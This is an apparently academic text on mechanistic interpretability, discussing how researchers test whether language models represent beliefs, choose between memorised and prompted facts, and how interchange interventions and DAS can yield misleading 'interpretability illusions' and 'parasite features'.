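A separate state at the end of the question determines whether the model answers with a character's belief or the real colour. When the question did not mention belief, the models usually gave the real colour, "red". Steele and colleagues then copied in the state from a prompt about someone's belief that a different object had a third colour. The answer changed to "blue" every time, as predicted, although "blue" was neither the original answer nor the colour in the source prompt. When they removed this state from ordinary runs of OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96 percent to zero.

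They also found that, in one model, a probe applied to the colour words classified each colour as believed or real with perfect accuracy, but swapping the state that controlled the colour did not transfer this distinction. The information was therefore present, but the swap did not show that the model used it. A researcher who relied on the probe would have looked for the distinction in the wrong place.

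The state at the end of the question resembles the switch in the lamp example. It selects which stored colour the model outputs, but it is not itself a belief that the cup is blue. To represent Anna's belief, the model needs both the stored colour and the state that selects it.

### A character's belief and the model's own

A model can represent Carla's belief without sharing it, just as a reader can follow what Othello believes about Desdemona without believing it. The restaurant stories already separate representing a belief from holding it, because Llama can use the fact that the cup contains coffee to answer a question about Carla and still answer "unknown" when asked about Bob.

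Zhu and colleagues looked for both perspectives in two smaller models in 2024. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that their probes could separately decode what a character believed and what an all-knowing reader of the story would know. The survey treats the reader's perspective as the model's own. That claim is too strong, because a reader can know which cupboard contains the chocolate in a story without believing that the chocolate exists.

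*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that designs and runs its own interpretability experiments. In one study, the system told models that a person held a false belief, for example that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. It then asked either where the final was or where James believed it was. In the small model Pythia-1B, disabling one attention head reduced accuracy about the person's belief from 86 to 34 percent, while accuracy about the facts was still 71 percent. Disabling three other heads reduced accuracy about the facts from 78 to 21 percent and raised accuracy about the person's belief to 100 percent.

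The heads that affect what the model says is true differ from those that affect what it says James believes. But each intervention may have made the model favour one answer to both questions. If disabling the three heads made the model say "Los Angeles" nearly every time, it would do very well on questions about James and badly on questions about the facts. The heads could therefore affect which answer the model gives without either group encoding a belief.

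Harding's criteria cover only what parts of a system represent, so meeting them does not establish what the whole system believes. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the states they found are beliefs. They mention that the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein require a belief to meet standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

A model's own belief should at least affect what it does when nobody is asking about a character. Suppose the coffee is in the blue cup, Anna believes it is in the red one, and a customer asks the model which cup to take. If the model uses its own information, it should recommend the blue cup. Changing the state that represents where the coffee is should change this recommendation but not the model's answer about where Anna thinks the coffee is. Changing the state that represents Anna's belief should change that answer but not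 the recommendation.

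## A remembered fact and a fact stated in the prompt

When a language model has learned that Paris is the capital of France and the prompt also says so, its answer "Paris" may rely on memory, on the prompt, or on both. Alice similarly had two reasons for her trip, each enough on its own. Most experiments instead put a false statement in the prompt, because the answer then shows which source the model followed.

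### When memory and prompt disagree

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, gave models prompts containing a false statement ("The capital of France is London"), a question, and an instruction either to ignore the statement or to listen only to it. A model passed if it answered "Paris" under the first instruction and "London" under the second. After extra training on the task, versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B passed 85 to 95 percent of the time.

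The researchers assumed that any model that succeeds must do three things: work out the remembered answer P, work out the stated answer C, and settle which to use. If W stands for the choice, then

answer = P if W is "memory", and C if W is "prompt"

In Llama, they swapped the output of the attention heads between two prompts that differed only in the instruction. Swapping it in layers 12 to 16, at the last position of the prompt, was enough to switch the answer. The answers entered later, with layer 24 involved in both. The model therefore seems to set W first and then use it to fetch an answer.

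They then used a method based on DAS to look for W along a single direction in layer 16. To test it, they deleted the instruction and set the coordinate along that direction to 6 for "prompt" or −6 for "memory". Llama passed 83 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent when it had the written instruction. The same direction also worked on a version of Llama without the extra training. That version passed 73 percent of the time when they set the coordinate, and much less often with written instructions.

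Like the state that determined whether the model answered with Anna's belief or the real colour, W selects an answer but is not itself a belief. The experiment also does not show whether models use this direction without intervention, since a large change to a state can alter an answer that the state does not normally affect.

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested this by varying how much authority a false claim had. Some prompts said "The grass is definitely purple" and others "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple." In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim in 90 percent of the "definitely" prompts and 14 percent of the "rumor" prompts. The researchers found a direction for authority using only prompts in which the claim was true. Adding four times the usual difference along this direction raised the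 14 percent to 76 percent, but the effect of such a large push is weak evidence about ordinary runs. They therefore also swapped naturally occurring values, copying the coordinate from a "definitely" prompt into the matching "rumor" prompt and the reverse, at eight layers in turn.

These swaps closed 68 percent of the gap in Qwen, 56 percent in Llama and 30 percent in OLMo, while swaps along random directions did almost nothing. Shih and colleagues add up the effects of the two swaps, so a complete transfer in both directions would score 200 percent, and the average swap in Qwen moved the model only about a third of the way. This is still good evidence that the state affects the choice in ordinary runs, but most of the effect of authority must pass through something else. Adding a second direction raised the average transfer in Qwen from 33 to 69 percent on new facts. However, directions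 fitted to shuffled authority labels did at least as well in all 99 attempts, so the second direction may have nothing to do with authority.

The direction was also specific to the task. A direction learned from questions about colours closed 9 percent of the gap on questions about what objects are made of, compared with 57 percent for one learned from those questions. A researcher therefore can't assume that a direction found for one kind of fact will work for another.

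### Heads that seem to favour memory

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a model that support the remembered fact and those that support the stated one. They used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The remembered answer, "Apple", beat the stated one in only 4 percent of cases in GPT-2 and 30 percent in Pythia-6.9B. The researchers then multiplied attention to the stated answer by five in two GPT-2 heads and three Pythia heads. With this change, the remembered answer won half the time in both models.

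A model gives every possible next word a score and favours the word with the highest. Ortu and colleagues found that these heads attend to the stated answer, "Google", and lower its score, but do little to raise the score of the remembered answer, "Apple". More attention to "Google" therefore helps "Apple", though the heads don't appear to supply the remembered fact. If the prompt correctly gave "Apple" as the answer, the same heads might lower the score of the right answer.

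Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found that the main results held for GPT-2 and Pythia. The original test set was supposed to contain only facts that the model knew, but GPT-2's first choice was right for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, so they removed the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model favored the remembered fact over the stated one in 15 percent of cases, and similar changes to individual heads raised this to only 22 percent.

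They also found that the prompt's wording affected the answer as much as the heads did. When the prompt ended with "What company developed iPhone? Answer:" instead of the repeated sentence, GPT-2 gave the remembered answer in about 50 percent of cases rather than 5 percent, with no change to its heads. Much of the stated fact's advantage apparently came from the model's tendency to finish a repeated sentence the same way.

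A more serious problem for our question is that a model could often get the "remembered" answer by copying it from the prompt. More than half the prompts were about cars or computers, and most of the product names in them began with the maker's name, as in "Nintendo DS Lite". Boosting the two heads in GPT-2 made the model favor the true answer mainly for subjects of this kind. For most others, it still favored the false answer stated in the prompt. An experiment that tests memory against the prompt needs prompts that don't contain both answers.

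We also cannot assume that a head has the same role in every prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that removing almost any component made the remembered answer less likely when there was no conflict, but more likely when a coherent passage supported a false answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) concludes from this that intervening on a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either source. We may therefore learn little about prompts where the two sources agree from components identified in prompts where they conflict.

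### When memory and prompt agree

If the prompt contains the true statement that the capital of France is Paris, changing W has no effect on the answer, because both settings give "Paris". Deleting the statement doesn't show which source the model used either. If the model still answers "Paris", its memory was enough to produce the answer, but may have played no part while the statement was there, just as Alice's desire to send e-mail was enough to prompt her trip but played no part in it.

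Deleting the statement may not even show that memory was enough to produce the answer in the original prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that in more than 60 percent of cases, adding a passage, even an irrelevant one, made six models stop giving an answer they had learned in training. A model that correctly names a film's director when asked directly may fail to do so after a passage about medieval poetry.

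An interchange intervention can do better by using a source input that differs on one side only. Take a base prompt that says the capital of France is Paris and asks for the capital of France. One source prompt says that the capital of France is London. It has a different stated answer but the same remembered one. Another says that the capital of Italy is Paris and asks for the capital of Italy. Its stated answer is still "Paris", but its remembered answer is "Rome". If P and C have separate states, we can copy C from the first source or P from the second, and the results depend on how the model reached its original answer:

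| How the model reached "Paris" | Answer after C becomes "London" | Answer after P becomes "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | London | Paris |
| From memory alone | Paris | Rome |
| From both, with memory counting for more | Paris | Rome |

The swaps separate the first two cases, which no test of the unaltered answer could do, but the last two rows are identical. Suppose that memory adds 5 to the score of the word it supports and the statement adds 3. "Paris" starts with 8. When C becomes "London", the score for "Paris" drops to 5, which is still higher than the 3 for "London", so the answer stays the same even though the statement had contributed to it. Recording the scores would reveal the 3-point drop, but an experimenter who records only answers would conclude that the model ignored the prompt.

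The timing of the swap also matters. If it comes before the model has set W, the false statement might make the model switch to memory. The answer would remain "Paris", and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model had never relied on the statement. She can prevent this by holding W at its value from the original run, just as we held Alice's backup desire idle. If the swap comes too late, the model may have only one record of "Paris" left, and that record may not show whether it came from memory or the prompt.

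Minder and colleagues made similar swaps, changing the question when the model was told to use memory and the statement when it was told to use the prompt. The remembered and stated answers entered Llama through partly different layers, which suggests that the model handles the two sources somewhat separately. But the statements in their task were false, so the experiment does not show which source a model uses when the two agree.

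Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025) study agreement between memory and the prompt in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*. They argue that a single direction running from "memory" to "prompt" cannot describe it, because the midpoint could mean that both sources contribute a lot or that neither contributes anything. They therefore learned two perpendicular directions, one for each source, in versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Setting the two coordinates by hand gave the same answers as written instructions 83 to 96 percent of the time.

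When the two sources agreed, the models' activations lay further along the memory direction, and Islam and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory in these cases. This is weaker evidence than a one-sided swap because the researchers measured the two coordinates but did not test whether changing one would change the answer. The method also trained each direction to produce its source's answer, so when the sources agree, both directions are trained to produce the same word. Finally, the agreeing examples came largely from common-sense questions and the conflicting ones from false passages about Wikipedia facts, so the kind of question could explain the difference.

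### Spare heads

A model's backup can be a second route for the same information, as well as a second source of information. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 gives "Mary" a higher score than "John" more than 99 percent of the time. Three "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the end of the sentence.

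Wang and colleagues disabled all three heads by replacing their output with an average over sentences containing unrelated names. The lead of "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over. They picked out the eight most influential of these and called them backup name movers. Before the intervention, four of the eight had behaved much like ordinary name movers. The others had behaved differently, such as by copying both names equally.

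They also tested whether their full account, which includes these backups, was complete. If it was, disabling any set of heads should affect the described part of the network and the whole network equally. The account passed this test for random sets of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets where disabling the heads left the two up to 3.09 points apart, compared with a normal lead for "Mary" of about 3.56. The network evidently had ways of finding the name that the account left out.

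Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled this out as the general explanation by finding similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. The model completed 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". When the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer, a later one often contributed more. In one example, layer 20 partly compensated for an intervention on layer 18.

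They measured a layer's importance by replacing its output and recording two effects. The total effect is the change in the answer's score when the rest of the network is free to respond. The direct effect is the change when every other part keeps its original value. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, later parts restored about 70 percent of the lost score. If such a layer directly contributed 10 points to the score, replacing its output would lower the score by only about 3, so the total effect alone would greatly understate the layer's contribution.

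Measuring the direct effect applies the same repair that worked for Alice, but it holds everything else fixed, including the parts through which the layer normally acts. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct ones because they affect the answer by supplying information to later layers. The test should hold only the backups fixed and let the normal route respond as usual, which requires knowing which parts are backups and which are on the normal route.

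Only part of the recovery came from backups taking over. Some late layers normally lower the score of the leading word, and they lowered it less once an earlier layer had stopped raising it. This accounted for almost all of the recovery when the researchers intervened on layer 23. Weaker suppression makes an intervention look less effective, as a backup does, but it isn't a second cause that takes over when the first is removed.

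McGrath and colleagues ask whether an answer should be attributed to the layer that acts in the intact network or to the parts that compensate when that layer is removed. For a particular answer in an unaltered run, the layer that acted is responsible. The compensating parts explain why the model would have given the same answer without that layer.

Their method also shows that self-repair can happen after an interchange intervention. When they replaced a layer's output with its output on other prompts, later layers still compensated. If a swap doesn't change the answer, that is therefore only weak evidence that the replaced state had no role in producing it.

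Backup heads do not, however, give a model a second reason for its output, because the name movers and their backups all take "Mary" from the same sentence. Similarly, if Alice's usual bus had broken down and she had taken the next one, her reason for the trip would still have been to talk to her assistant. To find out whether a model relied on memory or on the prompt, we have to group its parts by the information they carry. Heads that read the statement in the prompt would count as one source, and a head that retrieves the fact from training would belong to another.

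### Overdetermination and chains of causes

Mueller explains how a network could hide two causes that are both active. Many units and outputs level off, so that once the input is large, adding more makes little difference. Suppose a model's probability of answering "Paris" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(8m + 8c − 4))

where m is 1 if memory contributes and c is 1 if the prompt does.

| Sources at work | Probability of "Paris" |
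|---|---|
| Both | 0.99999 |
| One | 0.982 |
| Neither | 0.018 |

Removing either source lowers the probability by less than 0.02, while removing both lowers it by 0.98. Each source therefore has a small effect alone, but researchers usually keep only effects above some threshold, and Mueller points out that this treats small effects as if they were zero. With a threshold of 0.05, they would discard both causes. Measuring the total inside the exponent avoids the problem here, because that total falls by 8 for each source removed.

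He adds that two parts can look redundant merely because the test inputs are too similar. For example, one unit may detect words about geography and another words about politics. Both may help predict the name of a country, and questions about capital cities may always activate both. More varied questions would activate one without the other. For our test, this means including prompts where the model can use only its memory or only the statement.

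Mueller also warns about causal chains like the one from the boulder to the hiker's survival, and the agreeing prompt creates another. The word "definitely" can make a model use the prompt instead of its memory, which can determine how it arrives at "Paris". But the answer does not depend on "definitely", since the model would have produced "Paris" from memory without it. Testing each link separately and joining the results would therefore lead to the false conclusion that the word affected the answer.

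The computer scientist Joseph Halpern gives sufficient conditions for a causal chain to hold: the first state can bring about every value of the middle one, and every route from the first state to the last goes through the middle one. A single unit or head rarely meets the second condition, because a network has so many routes around it. The combined activity of a whole layer may meet it, but is much harder to interpret.

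The obvious precaution is to test the whole chain at once. In GPT-2, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to make the name movers attend less to "John", and the name movers then copy "Mary". Wang and colleagues altered the position information in the first group's output and measured how much the model favored "Mary" over "John". This had at least 88 percent as large an effect as altering the second group, so the first group's influence reaches the answer.

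Looking only at the final answer can also miss intermediate steps. Mueller describes an earlier study of how the small model Pythia-70M continues numbered lists. The researchers kept only the states that affected the output, and their diagram showed a state for "the next number" with nothing leading to it. When Mueller looked for causes of that state rather than of the output, he found a chain from states for particular numbers to states for lists of numbers and then to states for increasing lists. An account of why a model used a belief may need to include such steps, even when changing one of them would not change the answer.

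### Facts stored in the weights

If the model never retrieves a remembered fact, there may be no activation to swap, so a researcher has to change the weights to test that belief directly.

Finding the place to make the change is hard. Researchers have intervened on activations to locate where a model recalls a fact, and then edited the weights there. Mueller cites a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, who found that these places are not the best ones to edit. He suggests this may be partly because the interventions miss some causes. Another possible reason is that activations show where a model uses a fact in one kind of prompt, while the weights that store it are spread more widely.

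One set of weights can hold several versions of a fact. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) examines such conflicts in four models, using biographies and real-world questions, and finds that the heads that most influence the outcome are mostly in the last layers. Changing those heads can steer the answer without removing either version from the weights. An edit that removed one version could also leave another that the model can still use.

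Suppose a researcher edits a model so that it completes "The capital of France is" with "Lyon". If she has changed a belief about France, the model should also say "Lyon" when she rephrases the question, and should direct a traveller who wants to visit the French capital to Lyon. It should still say that Rome is the capital of Italy and that the Louvre is in Paris. If only the original completion changes, she has altered a habit of wording. An edit that also changes the model's answer about Italy is too broad to show that the belief about France is separate from other beliefs.

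Even with a perfect edit, she could not immediately tell whether the model had used its memory when the prompt agreed with it. Once the weights encode "Lyon" while the prompt still contains "Paris", the conflict may change which source the model uses. The edit applies from the start of the run, so she cannot introduce it after the model has selected a source. She could instead record W in the unedited model and hold it at that value while running the edited one. If the answer changed to "Lyon", that would be good evidence that the original "Paris" had come from memory.

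## Alignments that pass the test by a false route

Backups can make a swap look less effective than it should. A swap can also mislead in the opposite direction, by changing the output exactly as a hypothesis predicts but through a route that was inactive in the original run. The experimenter would then credit a state that had no part in producing the original output.

### A network with three hidden units

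Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input. It has an input x, three hidden units and an output y:

h₁ = x

h₂ = 0

h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit carries the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every input, so they call it dormant. Only the third unit passes the input on to the output.

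Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping the state that holds the input should change the output from 1 to 5.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, unaltered | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, unaltered | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Swap h₁ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap h₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

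DAS can choose a direction like the one in the last row. The sum of h₁ and h₂ is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, so the swap has to raise it by 4. Because the swap can only change both units by the same amount, it adds 2 to each. The 2 added to h₁ doesn't affect the output, but the 2 added to h₂ is doubled, which raises the output to 5.

This works for every pair of inputs, so the direction has perfect IIA. Its information comes from h₁ and its influence on the output comes from h₂, although neither unit passes the test alone and the network never uses h₂ to copy anything.

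### The order of two names

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2, using sentences like the one where John gives Mary a drink. The name movers rely on a record of which name came first. The researchers used DAS to find a single direction for this record in each of two places.

One was the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The other was the MLP in layer 8, a block of hidden units that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activity don't affect anything later.

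Each source sentence had the names in the opposite order, so a successful swap should make GPT-2 answer "John". The table shows the percentage of "Mary"'s lead over "John" that each swap removed. A value above 100 percent means that "John" moved ahead on average.

| Swapped state | Lead removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
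| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP removed almost half the lead, but swapping the whole MLP slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a part that later layers cannot read. We would expect this from the three-unit example. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in both comparisons.

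Testing on new sentences would not have exposed the problem, because the researchers had already tested on new names, objects and sentence patterns. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, even though a random MLP has learned nothing about the order of names.

Makelov and colleagues also studied facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Swapping one direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but swapping the whole MLP had almost no effect. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues closely reproduced the effect of a common editing method by changing a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction that later layers ignore, the change had no noticeable effect. An edit can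 therefore change a model's answer without changing the part of the model that stores the fact.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the name. They argue that it is normal for a direction to have an ignored part. Activations vary with the input in many ways, and training does not keep that variation out of the directions the next layer ignores. In the three-unit network, every natural state has the form (x, 0, x), so the ignored unit h₁ also varies with x.

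Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the part of a direction that the output ignores is a bad check, because even the honest direction, h₃, fails it. The output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so only changes along the direction (0, 2, 1) affect it. Removing the ignored part of h₃ leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they swapped along what was left, the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

But this calculation uses a vector of length about 0.45, and a swap along a direction requires a vector of length 1. Makelov and colleagues rescale the vector before swapping. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the discrepancy, but it removes the discrepancy and gives an output of exactly 5. The check therefore passes h₃. It also passes the false direction, because the output of a single-output network depends on only one direction, and both h₃ and the false direction reduce to it. Wu and colleagues are right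 that the check can't be trusted in this network, though not for the reason they give.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the language-model experiments are stronger. An IIA of 4.2 percent would normally count as finding nothing, since GPT-2 gets 91.6 percent of these sentences right. Measuring the correct name's lead over the other name can make a negligible effect look large. If the probability of "Mary" falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, half the lead disappears but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by pointing out that several components often contribute to the same task, so three with an effect of this size could together change the answer. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they found an IIA of about 70 percent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 percent in the MLP, so the two groups agree that the useful record is in the residual stream.

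In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this tests only the hypothesis "return the source's answer" and reveals nothing about how the model recalls facts. A direction fitted to one pair would probably not work on other pairs.

The three-unit network shows that a false direction can have a perfect IIA, but the 2023 experiments do not show that one can reach a high IIA in a language model. Wu and colleagues would call the three-unit network's hidden route an interesting fact about the network, and they would be right, because the route determines how the network would respond if h₂ changed. But h₂ was 0 when the network turned an input of 1 into an output of 1, so the route did not produce that output.

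Another description of the same network makes the direction look genuine. In rotated coordinates, the network computes x − x + x, and the swap replaces the first x. The direction then contributes to every output, but an equal and opposite contribution always cancels it. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible but find it unlikely for GPT-2, because exact cancellation would have to be common and because random weights work just as well.

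### An idle neuron for gender

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a false route that does not need a dormant unit. They start with an ordinary language model that chooses "is" after "key" and "are" after "keys", and imagine adding a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

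Consider the absurd hypothesis that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Let g be the new neuron's activation, and let n be a state that makes the verb plural when n is above 0. Suppose n is −0.5 for both "man" and "woman", since both are singular. The base is "The man next to the counter", and the source replaces "man" with "woman".

Swapping along the direction halfway between g and n raises their sum from −1.5 to 0.5, so g and n each rise by 1. That moves n from −0.5 to 0.5, so the model answers "are", and gender appears to control the verb.

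Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. It has two ingredients:

- **A discriminating direction** separates the inputs by some property. The coordinate along it is above a positive threshold for every input with the property and below the matching negative threshold for every input without it.
- **A steering direction** controls some aspect of the output. The output has one form when the coordinate is above a threshold and the other form when it is below the matching negative threshold.

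In a parasite feature, these directions have nothing to do with each other in the model's normal operation, and the alignment map joins them.

Rotations limit how much a swap can change n, because a swap in rotated coordinates reads and writes along the same direction. If n were −3 for singular subjects, the swap above would raise it only to −2, and the verb would stay singular. A general linear map can read from g and write to n with any multiplier. With a multiplier of 2, the difference of 2 between "man" and "woman" adds 4 to n, raising it from −3 to 1.

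Sutter and colleagues prove that some linear map will pass the test whenever the two directions exist and the groups of inputs are compact and far enough apart. Under stricter conditions, a rotation will also pass. For swaps between inputs of the same gender, their proof shows that the output stays the same, which is the correct result only if the output already matched the hypothesis. A normal model outputs "The woman is", which contradicts the gender hypothesis, so checking unaltered runs would be enough to reject it.

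### Agreement and addition

Sutter and colleagues then looked for parasite features in real models, without adding any neurons. They used a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than ordinary DAS. For the gender hypothesis, they trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 new ones.

In Pythia-1B, the more flexible map made gender influence the verb more strongly than rotation alone. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the flexible map multiplied the odds of the predicted verb form by about 17, while rotation multiplied them by about 8. In GPT-2 Medium, both multiplied the odds by about 12, so restricting the search to rotations does not reliably prevent the problem.

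Unlike the gender hypothesis, the one tested in the addition experiment is a hypothesis that researchers have seriously proposed. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, writes 1 and carries 1 to the tens. Researchers who built a benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that language models might also have a variable for the carry. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

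Llama-3.1-8B answers more than 99 percent of such sums correctly, so checking unaltered runs would not rule out this hypothesis. Rotation alone failed to find a carry variable, but the more flexible map found one in layer 20 that worked on at least 96.6 percent of new cases. A researcher could easily have concluded from this that the model carries the one.

But Sutter and colleagues also trained maps to make the same carry information change the answer by each number from 1 to 9. Every map succeeded at least 96.6 percent of the time. A carry never changes a sum by 7, so the state they found for 7 must be false. Since the search succeeded for all of these numbers, its success for 10 is very weak evidence that the model uses the carry this way. These results do not prove that the state for 10 is false.

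Sutter and colleagues also removed the two coordinates from the model's activations. Accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.12 percent on average, with a spread of 0.13. Accuracy hardly depends on the state, but the model may still use it, since they acknowledge that other parts could compensate for the loss.

When the researchers set the two coordinates to many different values, the model's answer changed along one diagonal, while inputs with and without a carry separated along the other. Both groups of inputs lay in a region where the answer did not change. By contrast, for a genuine feature, the grammatical number of the subject, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs, so their positions explained the verbs the model normally chose.

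In another example, Llama should judge the sentiment of sentences like "The concert was impressive and rewarding" from their adjectives. Sutter and colleagues trained a map to rely instead on whether the subject was entertainment or food. Copying the state from a sentence about breakfast made "negative" about 37 times more likely relative to "positive", even though both sentences were favourable. The test used nouns and adjectives that did not appear in training.

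### How parasite features differ from the 2023 case

In the three-unit network, the information comes from a unit that nothing else uses, and the influence comes from a unit that never changes. A parasite feature doesn't require either kind of unit. The model may use gender to choose between "he" and "she", and it uses grammatical number whenever it chooses a verb. Both directions are active in ordinary runs, and only the connection between them is false.

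This makes parasite features harder to detect. Removing the part that later layers don't use may not help, because the model may use the discriminating direction for something else. The altered state also won't always look strange, because it may resemble a state that the model reaches naturally from another input, such as one with a plural subject. Sutter and colleagues regard the 2023 illusion as a special case of their own.

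Li and colleagues' method for sorting inputs into groups would not necessarily help either, because it relies on finding inputs where swaps fail. Under the conditions of the proof, swaps of a parasite feature can succeed on every pair.

### States that no input produces

Copying values from a real run guarantees that the copied part of a state is natural, but not that the combined state is. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with natural states that fill a disc of radius 1. If the source is at (1, 0) and the base is at (0, 1), copying the source's first coordinate into the base produces (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. The same problem arises for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates.

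They found such unnatural states with three common methods, including Boundless DAS on the price task. The earlier results can still be right, because an unnatural state is harmless for many purposes if the difference does not affect later computation. For example, if the network uses only the sign of a number, it doesn't matter that the number is 4 when it would normally be 2.

Other unnatural states activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. In one of their small networks, class A inputs produce the hidden states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and one class B input produces (0, 0, 1, 0). The network answers "A" if any unit in the next layer is active, and one of those units computes

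max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

This unit is 0 for all three states. To turn B into A, an experimenter might add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), the unit rises to 0.5, and the network outputs "A". The intervention works through a unit that no natural A activates, so it only appears to identify what makes an input an A.

The same altered state can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extension of this network, another input can push the answer to a third class, C, but normally only when that input exceeds 1. After the intervention, 0.75 is enough. An experimenter who tested only lower values would not notice the change. Grant and colleagues point out that nobody can test every context.

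Grant and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which adds a penalty to DAS. For each swap, they average natural states that have the variable values the swap should produce, and penalise the distance between this average and the altered state. On the price task, a small penalty made the altered states more natural without lowering the IIA. In artificial tasks, alignment maps trained this way also worked better on classes of input they had not been fitted to. But they warn that smaller departures from the normal range can still activate hidden pathways, and they have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

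Sometimes the hypothesis itself requires an impossible state. In 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so there must be a carry. No real sum has a carry of 0 with that total, so if the experimenter sets the carry to 0 and keeps the total at 11, there are no natural states to average. The experimenter would have to restate the hypothesis, for instance by recording only the final digit, 1, instead of the total, since a final digit of 1 also occurs in sums without a carry.

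### Checking the route

The most direct check is to trace what sets a state and what reads it. Makelov and colleagues did this for their direction in the residual stream and found that the heads that signal the position of the repeated name write to it. The direction is also close to the one that most affects which name the name movers attend to. Their similarity is 0.78, where 1 means identical and random directions score about 0.03. These findings are much better evidence that GPT-2 uses the direction than the change in its answers alone.

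Another check compares a learned swap along one direction with a swap of the whole state. If only the one-direction swap changes the output, the network may never produce that effect by itself. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) applies this check and raises a doubt even about the successful direction in GPT-2, because swapping that direction changed 74.8 percent of answers while swapping the entire residual stream changed only 54.8 percent. Part of the direction's effect may therefore be artificial, although something else in the residual stream may normally oppose it. The paper adds that staying within the normal scale does not rule out an artificial effect, because a swap along one direction never moves a state further than the full difference between two natural states.

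The addition experiment suggests an easy control. Before accepting a hypothesis, the experimenter can fit the same kind of map to hypotheses she knows to be false. If these score just as high, a high score is weak evidence for the hypothesis she believes.

Better statistics don't rule out a false route, because an alignment that takes one can still have a high, precisely measured score. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends stating which inputs and interventions a score covers and giving a margin of error. By the simplest bound it uses, 738 randomly chosen swaps are enough to estimate a score to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, if the experimenter fixes the number in advance. These practices guard against lucky samples and selective testing.

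It is not yet clear which checks work best. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) constructs cases in which the harmful interventions are known, then scores methods for detecting them.

### A belief that was present but idle

The same error could occur with beliefs. Suppose a network has both of Clouseau's beliefs. It uses the belief about the hotel when someone asks where to stay, but reaches the verdict "the butler is lying" from the belief about the train alone. The hotel belief would then provide a discriminating direction, and whatever state controls the verdict would provide a steering direction.

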